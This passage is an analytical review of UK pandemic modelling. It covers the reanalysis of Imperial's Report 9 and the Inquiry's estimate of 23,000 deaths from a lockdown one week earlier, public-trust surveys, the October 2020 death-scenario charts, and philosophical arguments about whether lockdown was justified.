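The results therefore depend less on schools than on what happens after three months. Matt Keeling, a Warwick modeller on SPI-M, stressed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9* that all the simulated measures end at once and the second wave then spreads uncontrolled. Mark Woolhouse called the scenario "probably unrealistic", since ministers were already bringing restrictions back when the paper came out in October 2020. He still thought it illustrated that a lockdown solves an immediate crisis but not the long-term problem.

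Rice and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that a broad lockdown, as opposed to shielding the most vulnerable, had been predicted to cause more deaths in the long run. Their tables support this only for a temporary lockdown with no vaccine at the end of it. In Report 9's suppression scenarios, the government brings measures back whenever intensive care admissions rise, and far fewer people die. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020, nine months after schools closed.

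A later comparison suggests that the effect was real but small. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* fitted a model to the epidemics of 74 countries from 2020 to 2022, then simulated each with schools open throughout. Its middle estimate for the UK was that closures increased Covid-19 deaths by 7%, the worst result of any country, compared with 36% in Rice's table. The study also found that closures reduced peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of the 74 countries. Reducing that pressure was the main reason for closing schools in March 2020.

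A spokesperson for Imperial said the Edinburgh work confirmed that Imperial's modelling had been "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions". A rerun with the same inputs can show only that the modelling was reproducible. Keeling said he could not tell whether the Edinburgh group had examined the model's assumptions or had just rerun the code and analysed the output.

### Matching a scenario with what happened

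A scenario can be tested against events only if the government took roughly the assumed measures at the assumed stage of the epidemic, and if deaths are counted over the same period and place, using the same definition. If all of that matches and the numbers still differ, the inputs or the model itself are wrong.

The Edinburgh group came closest to doing this. They had CovidSim start all four suppression measures on 23 March, the date of the real stay-at-home order, and keep them in place for 91 days. They also adjusted the start of the epidemic so that the model reached about 15,600 deaths by 9 April. The simulated deaths then followed the recorded ones to June if R0 was between 3.0 and 3.5, well above Report 9's highest value, and the epidemic had begun earlier than Imperial had assumed. Edeling's team also concluded that the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Even their wide ranges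 of simulated deaths did not cover the recorded deaths well, and using real hospital admissions to set the triggers did not help much.

Rice and colleagues concluded that CovidSim would have given a good forecast with an R0 of about 3.5. But they chose that value after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that changing other inputs might have fitted the data too. Their best fit had about 10% of the population infected in the first wave, but antibody surveys in the summer of 2020 found about 5%. They suggest that deaths in care homes explain the gap, and other scientists argued that the surveys missed some infections. If the surveys were right, the program matched the deaths with about twice as many infections as occurred, so two errors must have partly cancelled out.

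Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths was about half the 40,800 that the UK had recorded by July. Report 9's suppression scenarios are harder to set against the actual deaths, but the comparison is still unfavourable. With all four measures and an R0 of 2.4, the report gives between 8,700 and 51,000 deaths over two years, depending on when distancing starts and stops. The UK had exceeded most of those totals in about four months. It had introduced its measures after all of the report's triggers had been reached, and the virus was spreading faster than in the report's central case.

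The death total for the whole pandemic cannot fairly be compared with any of these numbers. The BMA, the doctors' union, puts it at 230,000 in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. That is close to the 250,000 that Report 9 gave for the best mitigation, but only by coincidence. The scenario had one main wave of a single form of the virus, three or four months of measures and no vaccine, whereas the real total covers several years, three national lockdowns in England, new variants and mass vaccination. For the same reasons, the total does not show that the 510,000 for no action was wrong.

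Recht compares the 230,000 deaths with the 20,000 and rejects the excuse that governments carried out the policy badly. He argues that doctors cannot claim a treatment works if patients will not take it, and that modellers should be held to the same standard. This is a reasonable way to judge whether suppression was good advice, and Report 9 itself warned that nobody knew how people would respond to such measures over a long period. But it is a poor test of the calculation, because Report 9's suppression scenarios kept distancing in force for most of two years, whereas England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 and did not lock down again until 5 November. Deaths that resulted from reopening are weak evidence of what would have happened if the country had stayed closed.

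### How fast the epidemic was growing

Report 9's most important error was to underestimate how fast the epidemic was growing. Its central case had infections doubling every five days, while Ferguson later estimated 3.7 to 4.2 days for mid-March. The Edinburgh group thought cases might have been doubling about every three days at the start of the month.

Over three weeks, infections multiply by about 18 if they double every five days, by 32 if they double every 4.2 days and by about 51 if they double every 3.7 days. A projection made in early March with the five-day figure could therefore have put infections at the end of the month at a half or a third of their true number.

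If each round of infection takes T days and infections double every D days, R0 is roughly 2^(T/D). With Report 9's average gap of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, a doubling time of five days gives an R0 of about 2.5, close to the paper's central value of 2.4. Ferguson's later estimate gives 2.9 to 3.4, which agrees well with the 3.0 to 3.5 the Edinburgh group needed to fit the deaths.

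By this formula, even Report 9's highest R0, 2.6, gives a doubling time of 4.7 days, which does not support Ferguson's view that the paper had explored doubling times as short as his later estimate. But the formula assumes that the gap between one infection and the next is always exactly 6.5 days. Real gaps vary, and the short ones speed up early growth, so the same R0 can produce a faster epidemic. Ferguson may therefore be right, but only about the top of the range. Readers who relied on the central figures would have expected a slower epidemic that less drastic measures could stop.

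### A lockdown one week earlier

The same arithmetic produced the best-known estimate in Hallett's report, that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, explained the calculation in a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The Inquiry took a 48% reduction in deaths up to 1 July 2020 from a paper by Knock and colleagues and from Ferguson's evidence, then subtracted the estimated deaths from the actual ones to get 23,000.

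The two figures imply that about 48,000 people died in England in the first wave, about 25,000 of whom would have died anyway. The 48,000 is higher than the 40,800 deaths recorded for the whole UK by July, probably because the recorded count included only people who had tested positive.

A cut of nearly half from acting one week earlier is modest by the standards of exponential growth. If infections doubled every four days and the whole response had come seven days earlier, every later number would have been about 70% lower, because seven days is nearly two doublings. A 48% reduction corresponds to roughly one doubling.

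The bigger difficulty is that "a week earlier" covered more than the lockdown. In its executive summary, the Inquiry described the effect of a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March. But Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the modellers had brought forward both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures of 16 March by a week. In the simulated England, people therefore began to avoid one another on 9 March and had to stay at home from 16 March.

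A government that ordered a lockdown on 16 March, without having asked for anything beforehand, would have saved fewer than 23,000 lives, because the infections of the previous week would already have happened. Phone data also suggest that people cut most of their contacts between 16 and 23 March anyway, so an order on 16 March might have added less to their caution than the headline implied. No one has published a figure for a lockdown on that date without earlier measures. The 23,000 is better evidence that ministers should have brought in the voluntary measures sooner, as Hallett also found, than it is for the claim about the legal order alone.

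Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson made a similar objection in February 2026. As Johnston reported, they argued that the model mixed the effects of earlier legal restrictions with those of earlier voluntary changes in behaviour. The regulator's exchange with Ferguson supports them on this point. They also said the estimate rested on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading, how the public would have reacted and how the NHS would have coped.

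The least certain of these assumptions is the one about public reaction. The UK had reported ten deaths by 12 March, and it is hard to say how many people would have stayed away from pubs and offices on 9 March, when the danger still seemed remote. The other assumptions are safer. There was plenty of data on the spread of the virus in March 2020 by the time the estimate was made. Fewer patients would have made things easier for the NHS, so the assumption about the health service is unlikely to have exaggerated the benefit.

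Heneghan and Jefferson were less convincing when they dismissed the work as a scenario exercise for policymakers and not a published study, because the 48% came from an academic paper as well as from Ferguson's testimony. But they identified an inconsistency in the Inquiry, since Hallett had criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts and then, in her own summary, presented a scenario as something that modelling "has established".

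An UnHerd columnist objected on different grounds, citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. The columnist called a reduction of almost half from one extra week "simply not credible". The meta-analysis's figure is an average over many places and dates, so it cannot rule out a large effect from acting a week earlier in a country where infections were doubling every four days. It does support the suspicion that much of the benefit would have come from people's own caution and the voluntary measures, which the Inquiry's summary had left out of its description.

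Having 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July also does not necessarily mean that 23,000 lives would have been saved in the end, because people who escaped infection in the spring could catch the virus in the autumn. The Edinburgh tables are an extreme example. In England the effect would probably have been small. Only 5% to 10% of the population caught the virus in the first wave, so halving that would have left only a few more people in every hundred without immunity when the second wave came, and vaccination was then only weeks or months away.

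Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied for it in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* on the same day as the regulator's letter. He accepted that "established" was too definitive, and pointed out that the main report says it is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths by 23,000. He did not withdraw the figure. He wrote that Hallett had based her finding on all the evidence and that one model's uncertainty did not change it. The Inquiry, which had eight more reports to publish, promised stricter checks on statistics in its summaries. Its *Inquiry Module Reports* page now mentions both letters beside the report.

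That month the Inquiry also issued an amended copy of the report's first volume, linked from Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), but neither letter mentions it. In reply to the other half of the regulator's complaint, Connah wrote that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made clear that it took voluntary restrictions into account, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". The Inquiry therefore corrected how certain the 23,000 figure had sounded, but did not change its account of which measures would have had to come a week earlier.

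## Trust: the code dispute and the October 2020 charts

A modelled number that sounds too certain can mislead people and make them trust whoever presents it less. In May 2020, programmers and newspapers attacked the code behind Report 9. On 31 October, the government's chief scientific adviser showed a television audience a chart on which deaths in England passed 4,000 a day. In surveys that year, people reported less trust in ministers and somewhat less in science, but it is much harder to say why.

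### Trust in whom

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of whoever gives information and trust as an act of whoever receives it. The two can move in opposite directions. Imperial made its work easier to check by releasing CovidSim, and in that sense became more trustworthy, but it also gave critics material for a month of hostile articles.

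It also matters who or what people trust. In May 2020 somebody could think that CovidSim was badly written, believe Whitty, distrust Johnson and still stay at home. A general question about "trusting the science" would reveal little about these separate attitudes.

Weinberg (2022), in *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, distinguishes distrust from mistrust. People who distrust politicians expect harm or betrayal from them, while those who mistrust them are only cautious and double-check what they hear. An engineer who wanted to read CovidSim's code before believing its results was mistrustful in this sense, and scientists normally welcome that kind of caution.

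### What British surveys found

The most frequent measurements of confidence in government come from University College London's COVID-19 Social Study. Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, analysed 220,755 questionnaires that 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales completed between 24 April and 11 June 2020. Respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7, with people in Scotland and Wales rating their devolved governments. In England, confidence had risen as the lockdown began. It fell after 10 May, when the government announced a staged reopening, held steady for a fortnight, then fell again from 22 May and had not recovered by mid-June. By the autumn, when more than 70,000 people had taken part in the study, the Nuffield Foundation's *Significant rise of ‘no confidence’ in government’s handling of COVID-19* reported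 a further loss of confidence in England.

Two other surveys asked about science itself. *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* (Gooberman-Hill, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,025 adults in England by the polling company YouGov between 5 and 13 November 2020. *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling* (McCabe and Donnelly, 2023) reports a survey of 504 UK adults from an online panel in July 2021. It also covers 202 people recruited through Twitter, mostly followers of researchers, and this group held more extreme views than the panel. The table gives the panel's answers.

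| What people rated | Earlier (from memory) | When asked | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust scientific information on coronavirus "a lot" | 37% (March 2020) | 25% (November 2020) | Gooberman-Hill and colleagues |
| Trust that information not much or not at all | 19% | 26% | Gooberman-Hill and colleagues |
| Trust UK scientists "a lot" to do accurate, reliable research | 48% (before March 2020) | 40% (November 2020) | Gooberman-Hill and colleagues |
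| Trust UK scientists not much or not at all | 12% | 18% | Gooberman-Hill and colleagues |
| Reliability of models for informing health policy, out of 10 | 6.3 (before the pandemic) | 6.9 (during the pandemic, asked July 2021) | McCabe and Donnelly |
| No trust at all in government health advice | 10% (before the pandemic) | 25% (during the pandemic, asked July 2021) | McCabe and Donnelly |

The earlier figures rely on respondents' memories. Someone disillusioned by November may have remembered trusting the science in March more than they really did, which would exaggerate the fall. Weinberg avoided this problem by questioning the same people in April 2020 and December 2021. Their trust in MPs fell by 13%, to 3.08 out of 7. It fell by 19% among respondents who had Johnson in mind when they answered and by 16% among those thinking of the government, but hardly changed among those thinking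 of their own local MP.

People seem to have separated the modellers from the ministers. In the same panel, the average rating of modelling rose while the share with no trust in official health advice more than doubled. One of McCabe and Donnelly's Twitter respondents wrote, "I trusted the scientist[s] not the politicians". The paper lists Ferguson's centre at Imperial among its authors' affiliations, so a sceptic may want someone else to repeat the result. The rating also dates from July 2021, when most adults had had a vaccine and the quarrels of spring 2020 were a year old.

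Weinberg found that people who had lost more trust in politicians were less likely to wear a mask everywhere the law required, and that unvaccinated respondents had lost almost twice as much trust as vaccinated ones. However, only a tenth of the sample was unvaccinated, and the cause could run the other way, since people who resented masks may have lost trust in the government for imposing them.

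### May 2020: three stories at once

None of these studies isolates the effect of the code dispute on trust, and none of the researchers reports asking whether people had heard of it. The dates provide slight evidence about this effect. Ferguson stepped back from SAGE on 5 May, after breaking the lockdown rules. The Lockdown Sceptics review was online by 7 May, the government announced the reopening on 10 May, and the Sunday Telegraph called the model a "buggy mess" on 17 May. On 22 May The Guardian and the Daily Mirror reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had travelled 420 km to a family estate during lockdown with his child and his wife, who had suspected Covid-19.

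Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright describe falls in confidence after 10 May and 22 May. The Sunday Telegraph's story appeared between those dates, in a fortnight when confidence in England was level or rising slightly. The steepest fall came on 25 May, when Cummings defended himself on television and Google searches for his name peaked.

They tested the link to Cummings in two ways. Confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments did not fall in the same three weeks, and neither did people's confidence that the health service would cope or that they could get food and medicine. General gloom about the pandemic would probably have lowered all of these. The comparison with Scotland and Wales is also evidence, though weaker, against the code dispute as an explanation, because people there could read about CovidSim too and their governments had also locked down in March.

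The UCL questionnaire measured confidence in governments, so a Sunday Telegraph reader could have lost all faith in Imperial and still given the government the same score, or a higher one for starting to reopen. The data show no visible damage to confidence in the government from the code story, but they can't rule out damage to confidence in modellers.

The effect of Ferguson's own breach on trust is just as hard to isolate. Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright note that Cummings was the first senior figure not to apologise and resign immediately after a breach. Ferguson had apologised and stepped back, which may be why his case had no obvious effect on the government's score. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) offered another explanation for the Cummings effect, that trust in England was already lower and the affair may have been a "last straw".

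The same study found that adherence to the rules had been slipping slowly before 22 May, and that the gap between England and the other two nations grew afterwards. The reopening could explain some of that gap, since the government in England had just relaxed its message and the Scottish and Welsh governments had not.

### Experiments on uncertain and changing projections

Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments in May and June 2020 with more than 6,000 American adults. Participants read different statements about Covid-19 models, then gave their views on using models to guide policy and on science in general. Comparing their answers can isolate the effect of a statement, which is hard to do with ordinary surveys during a crisis because they can't separate causes that occur in the same month.

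The effect of criticising the models depended heavily on who did it. Support for using them to guide reopening was 13% lower among people who read a dismissive quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, and support for science fell too. Republican criticism had little effect, and Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models* that it even raised support among Democrats. Kreps and Kriner's explanation is that Americans expected Republicans to attack the models and discounted their criticism, but took notice when a Democrat did the same.

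Alarming messages at first raised support for using models by 21%, mostly among people with less knowledge of science, according to Cornell University's summary, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). Its example is a magazine article that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". But when participants learned that scientists had reversed a projection, the gain shrank or trust in science fell. Kerr and colleagues report that participants also trusted scientists less when they saw a range for future deaths instead of a single number.

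Despite that last result, British experiments suggest that Report 9 could have included error bars without losing much trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, published on the day of the stay-at-home order, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, some saw a number with a range, and some read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

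The researchers express such differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a *d* of 0.75, which is large for a single sentence, and trust in the people who wrote the report by 0.28. With the range, the drops were 0.17 and 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. Readers of a vague warning learn that something may be wrong but not how much, so they may imagine the worst.

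These were facts about the present, and people might react differently to projections. Kerr and colleagues therefore showed 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of Covid-19 deaths or a projected number, again with no uncertainty, a range or a vague sentence about uncertainty. The range did little harm to trust in either case. Their earlier study of hospital admission rates, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, had found much the same: a range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source.

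The disagreement with Kreps and Kriner may arise because trust in scientists generally is not the same as the trustworthiness of the people behind one number. American politics may also explain it. The British experiment is the better guide for a British modeller deciding whether to print a range, and it suggests that the Imperial team would have lost little trust by printing one in Report 9.

The American results on criticism and reversals are harder to apply to Britain. No British party had a settled position on epidemic models before 2020. Matt Ridley and David Davis, who attacked CovidSim in the Telegraph, were both Conservatives criticising science that a Conservative government had used. If surprise makes criticism more persuasive, theirs may have been unusually persuasive, but that is a guess based on American data.

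These experiments also cannot reproduce the experience of newspaper readers, who saw one side's claims week after week rather than one paragraph on a screen. When McCabe and Donnelly asked their British panel how they felt when government advice changed because of new evidence, 44% said they trusted it more, 13% said less, and most of the rest said it made no difference. But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and a forecast that seems to have failed may feel different from advice updated with new evidence.

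### From 21 September to 31 October

The second lockdown brought another dispute about a projection, but this time the advisers had put their recommendation in writing long before the public saw any chart. On 21 September 2020 SAGE advised ministers to consider a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown. Vallance later told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it was meant to push infections back down to their August level, where the test and trace system could do more to limit the spread. SAGE judged at the time that the system was having only a marginal effect.

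Vallance and Whitty also presented a scenario on television that month in which cases would reach 50,000 a day by mid-October if infections kept doubling. Critics called it scaremongering. Vallance told the MPs that the numbers had turned out close to the illustration, although infections had started from a higher level and doubled more slowly than in the scenario.

Johnson chose local restrictions in three tiers, which started in mid-October. The Treasury had opposed a circuit breaker, and SAGE's advice was soon out of date. The Independent's *Second wave death toll set to surpass 85,000 forecast* (2020) reported that, according to newly released SAGE papers, the second wave was by then too far advanced for a short lockdown to stop, and deaths could exceed the 85,000 in the government's planning scenario.

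On 30 October officials briefed Johnson. The agenda in the Cabinet Office's *Prime Ministers Briefing* (2020) covers national and local data, the effects of the strictest tier, and the NHS's situation and projections. By then the UK had recorded 45,766 Covid deaths. The next day, a Saturday, Johnson announced that England would lock down from 5 November, and Vallance presented the slides.

### The chart that peaked above 4,000

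The controversial chart showed four modelling groups' curves for daily deaths in England over the winter "if no changes in policy or behaviour". Three peaked at roughly similar heights. The fourth, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day, almost twice the next highest. The spring peak had been just over 1,000.

According to the UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020), the curves were "early working analysis" from the week of 9 October, about three weeks old when shown. The published slide carries a warning in capital letters that they were scenarios, not predictions or forecasts. The groups had drawn them up to help officials write a new reasonable worst case, and SPI-M-O had not combined them into an agreed view.

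Officials had told the groups to assume that R would be between 1.3 and 1.5 and might rise by 10% during the winter. The day before the briefing, the government had published an estimate of 1.1 to 1.3. Over ten rounds of transmission, or roughly nine weeks, infections grow about 29-fold with an R of 1.4 and about sixfold with an R of 1.2. These figures ignore immunity, which would slow growth in both cases. The tiers had also come into force after the modellers did their work, so the condition in the chart's title, no change in policy, no longer held when the chart was shown on television.

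Because the curves began in early October, anyone could compare their first weeks with what had happened. Two days after the briefing, Daniel Howdon, a health economist at Leeds, and Carl Heneghan did so in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths* (2020). They did not have the data, so they read the values off the chart with software.

| Curve | Deaths a day on 1 November |
| --- | --- |
| Public Health England and Cambridge | About 1,000 |
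| Imperial | About 486 |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | About 266 |
| Warwick | About 234 |
| Recorded (average) | Just over 200 |

Two of the four curves were close, but the other two were far too high. Vallance told MPs much the same the next day. Howdon and Heneghan also pointed out that a Cambridge unit was publishing lower projections every week. On 12 October it expected 588 deaths on 30 October, and by 21 October it expected 324 on 31 October. Newer, lower figures were therefore available when the government chose to show the old ones.

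Comparing the curves with what happened is a fairer test than most scenarios get, but the curves assumed a higher R than the real one. That difference explains part of the gap, and model error may explain another part. Without the full assumptions for each group, outsiders could not separate the two.

### The other slides

Reports of a "withdrawn" or "corrected" death chart often confused the 4,000 curve with the next two slides. The government corrected those two slides, not the curve. They showed SPI-M-O's projections of hospital admissions and deaths for the following six weeks, which Vallance had described as more reliable than the winter scenarios.

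The error was in the interquartile range, the band that contains the middle half of the results. City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reported that the top of the band for early December fell from about 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000. A note on the reissued slides says that this does not affect the insights from the analysis. The conclusion that admissions and deaths were rising quickly still held, but the change would have mattered to viewers who had learned on Saturday that deaths might go well past the spring peak, because the corrected band stopped at about that peak.

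On 9 November the Conservative peer Peter Lilley asked the government in the House of Lords about the reissued charts and the decisions based on such statistics (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

### The advisers before MPs

Vallance and Whitty appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 3 November, the day before Parliament voted on the lockdown. Vallance said he had presented the curves as a scenario, and if that had not come across, "I regret that". He agreed that the highest curve was an outlier but would not call it discredited, because a worst case is supposed to be something governments act to prevent. He urged MPs to look at the six-week projections, which had tracked events well over the previous month.

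Jeremy Hunt, the former health secretary, asked why the public had been shown one slide with deaths reaching two to four times the spring peak, then another with hospital admissions rising by about a quarter. Vallance answered that they covered different periods. The six-week projection ended about three weeks before the scenarios peaked, and at the growth rate at the time, the epidemic would more than double in three weeks. The slides therefore contradicted each other less than they seemed to, but viewers at home could not have worked that out. Hunt also quoted the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who co-authored the 2020 experiments on uncertainty and had been "very unimpressed" by the winter chart.

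Whitty said he had never used a projection of more than six weeks in his advice to ministers. He preferred to look at what had already happened. English hospitals had 536 Covid-19 patients on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 on the day he spoke. The rise from 2,500 to 10,000 implies that the number doubled about every 17 days. A statement on the Science Media Centre website gives the same rate for hospital admissions. At that rate, there would have been 20,000 patients by 20 November, the date when an NHS slide showed bed use passing the spring peak. The NHS expected that around 4 December it would run out of surge capacity and of beds freed by postponing other treatment.

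Hunt also objected that doctors had better treatments than in the spring, so the same number of infections should cause fewer deaths. Whitty accepted this, but said that even if the death rate had halved, the best anyone could hope for, one more doubling of infections would cancel the gain.

The MPs had a better argument about the tiers. The committee's chair said positive tests in Liverpool had fallen from about 3,500 a day to 1,900 since the strictest restrictions began, and asked whether the projections took this into account. Vallance said they reflected whatever effects had appeared in the data by then. Whitty thought that most of the fall was among young adults, who seldom need a hospital bed, and that infections among older people were still rising. He may well have been right, but the MPs could not check because the government had not published the NHS's model of its capacity.

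### The regulator's demand

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks how public bodies use figures, issued a statement on 5 November. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Office for Statistics Regulation calls for UK governments to provide more transparency*, all four UK governments had used data to justify decisions that affected everyone, but had not consistently supported those data with transparent information. In the letter that accompanied the statement, *Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*, Humpherson wrote that the authority's chair, David Norgrove, had spoken to Vallance the day before. Humpherson made a similar objection in 2026 to the Inquiry's 23,000 figure.

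The most specific complaint came from the Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*. Hospital capacity was one of the main reasons for moving areas between tiers and for the national lockdown. Wales and Northern Ireland published information on it, but England and Scotland did not routinely. The regulator added that prompt publication removes the need for leaks. The BBC had obtained the death scenarios before the briefing, and The Spectator had printed a leaked version of the July worst case. Humpherson later told a parliamentary committee that he would raise any case in which the government relied on unpublished information in public.

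The regulator was asking the government to be more trustworthy and hoping that trust would follow, although the government could control only its own conduct. The British experiments give some support for that hope, because they suggest that officials who put numbers on uncertainty can be open about it without losing much trust.

### Did the charts decide anything?

The chart cannot have produced SAGE's advice, because SAGE recommended a lockdown 40 days before the briefing and more than two weeks before the modellers drew up the winter scenarios. The number of Covid-19 patients in English hospitals rose several times over between Johnson's decision against a circuit breaker and his decision to impose a lockdown, and his briefing on 30 October was about the NHS. Whitty's argument from doubling did not depend on a long-range model.

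Johnson had nevertheless seen the chart showing 4,000 deaths a day. Vallance confirmed this when Hunt expressed surprise that advisers would show the public something they had thought too unreliable for ministers. It is unclear how much the chart influenced Johnson, but it could have mattered. The committee's chair pointed out that the NHS had coped with about 1,000 deaths a day in April, so ministers would have had more options if they faced a repeat of April than if they faced 4,000 deaths a day. Most likely, hospital figures forced the decision and the chart made it easier to announce. Report 9 had played a similar part in March.

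### Missing code and missing assumptions

Ross Clark wrote in The Spectator that the government had been more open in the spring. He repeated the common claim that Report 9 sent Britain into lockdown, but his comparison was good. In March anyone could read the paper and see its assumptions and reasoning, whereas the October chart did not even name the group behind the 4,000 figure.

In March, the missing code mainly hindered specialists, since anyone could check the estimate of half a million deaths by hand. In October, even specialists had only four lines on a graph, without the inputs, and had to wait for the death figures to show that two of the projections were wrong. Publishing the inputs would have helped them more than publishing the code.

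The government could have prevented much of the October row with one more slide listing each group's name, its value of R and the date of its work. Vallance said he had wanted to share what the advisers had seen, and told MPs on 3 November, the day before they voted, that the assumptions would come out "very soon". Whitty complained that the committee kept demanding more data and then objected to getting too much. He had a point about the number of slides, but the MPs' main difficulty was with one chart they could not interpret.

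The October charts' effect on trust is as uncertain as the code dispute's. In a YouGov survey for Gooberman-Hill and colleagues that began on 5 November, five days after the briefing, 43% of respondents thought the information they received conveyed little or none of the uncertainty in coronavirus science. The researchers had no figure from before the briefing to compare it with.

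## Advice and advocacy: was it right to rely on the model?

Surveys can measure how much people trusted ministers and scientists, but not whether the decisions of March 2020 deserved that trust. The government closed schools and told people to stay at home based on evidence that everyone involved knew was uncertain. Philosophers have since argued about how much a government must know before it takes such measures, and about whether scientific advisers should say which option they favour.

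### The duty to know enough

In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties during the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, the philosophers Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2020) argued that governments had failed in their epistemic duty to have good enough grounds before acting. In criminal justice, they reasoned, a state may not imprison people without strong evidence of guilt, because losing one's liberty is a serious harm. Lockdown takes liberty from almost everybody, so they argued that it needs strong evidence too. They concluded that governments had not met this burden of justification, because the data and models of spring 2020 were poor.

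They do not claim that milder policies would have been better. In an extract on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2020), they accept that staying open could also have killed people, just as freeing a guilty defendant can be dangerous. They concede that a utilitarian, who compares only total benefits and harms, would have found either choice equally hard to justify. But liberals, they say, treat freedom as the default, so the heavier the restriction, the stronger the case for it must be. They decline to say exactly how strong, because any precise standard would be controversial, but they argue that the evidence met no plausible standard.

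White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021), in *When is Lockdown Justified?*, dispute the default. Nearly all liberals accept the harm principle, which lets a state restrict conduct that puts others at unreasonable risk. To show that the principle covers infection, they borrow an example from Brennan's earlier work. Astronauts visit an unexplored planet, drink the untreated water, come home, refuse quarantine and take their children to school. Brennan thinks the state may quarantine them by force, even though nobody knows whether they are infected.

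Lockdown, though, confines everyone, not just a few people who have run a special risk. One could compare ordinary life in an epidemic with driving, where each person endangers the others and all of them benefit from being allowed to do it. White and colleagues answer that the old and the ill would not share the benefit, because many of them would feel forced to stay at home. Their answer leaves open how likely the harm has to be to justify confinement. By 23 March between 1.9 and 2.3 million people in England had caught the virus, according to later modelling cited in *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch 2021). That is about one person in 27, so most of the people whom Johnson sent home that evening were not a danger to anybody. The case for confining them depends on nobody knowing which people were dangerous.

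White and colleagues also argue that the decision was urgent, because a government can lift a lockdown that proves too harmful but cannot undo infections. According to the modelling Birch cites, England had had only 20,000 to 28,000 infections by 2 March, and the total grew nearly 90-fold over the next three weeks. Waiting for better evidence would have let the epidemic grow, whereas a judge can adjourn a trial without making the crime any worse. Van Basshuysen and White (2021) add in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* that the standard Winsberg's group sets would effectively rule out acting at all in an emergency.

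The argument from urgency is persuasive for the middle of March, but it weakens over the following months. Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant object to continuing the lockdowns as well as to starting them, and by the summer of 2020 governments had had time to collect better evidence. White and colleagues defend only the first decision, in affluent countries like the UK, and agree that governments had to keep gathering evidence and revising their policies, so the two sides disagree much more about March than about the later months.

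### Was the evidence that poor?

Van Basshuysen and White mostly leave the moral premise alone and attack the factual ones.

Winsberg's group complained that early estimates of severity were far too high, and cited the World Health Organization's case fatality rate of 3.4%, which Report 9 did not use. The Imperial team assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die and 4.4% would need hospital, and van Basshuysen and White point out that later estimates agreed with the 0.9%. But that agreement could have been luck, and an epistemic duty concerns the grounds people had at the time. The better defence is that the 0.9% came from testing whole planeloads of passengers, ill or not, which avoids the bias towards severe cases that Winsberg's group had in mind.

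Winsberg's group also called the model's forecasts of intensive care demand too pessimistic, because hospitals had coped even though suppression was below the maximum. Van Basshuysen and White looked for the Report 9 scenario closest to what happened. Intensive care cases rose by about 300 in the week to 20 March. With that rise as the trigger for suppression and an R0 of 2.4, Report 9 gives a peak of 4,000 beds. At the actual peak in April, patients occupied about 3,900 beds in England alone.

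They call this "remarkably accurate", which is generous. They chose the row after the event, and they mention another, with a slightly less infectious virus and an earlier trigger, that gives 1,600 beds. The real virus also spread faster than the report assumed and the real measures were stricter, which would affect the result in opposite directions. Still, the comparison is enough to reject the charge that the report was too pessimistic, at least about suppression. The later sensitivity tests and the death toll both suggest that Report 9's suppression figures were too low.

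The critics also cited Sweden, where a model other than CovidSim, using some of Imperial's assumptions, had projected more than 15,000 deaths by the end of April 2020 even under strict suppression. In their reply, Winsberg's group switched to another Imperial paper, Report 12, which also used a different model, as van Basshuysen and White complain in *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* (2021).

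Winsberg's group suggested that epidemiologists lean towards overprediction because they suffer more for predicting too few deaths than too many. They gave Ferguson as an example, citing a forecast of 136,000 cases of the human form of mad cow disease, but his group had given a range of 63 to 136,000. They also attributed to him a bird flu figure of up to 150 million deaths, which came from David Nabarro, a United Nations official. Early fatality estimates do tend to be too high, but the papers they cite attribute this to doctors finding the sickest patients first. The theory about incentives could still be true, but modellers can also face pressure to give lower figures, as Ferguson did when he avoided the half-million figure on the radio in February 2020.

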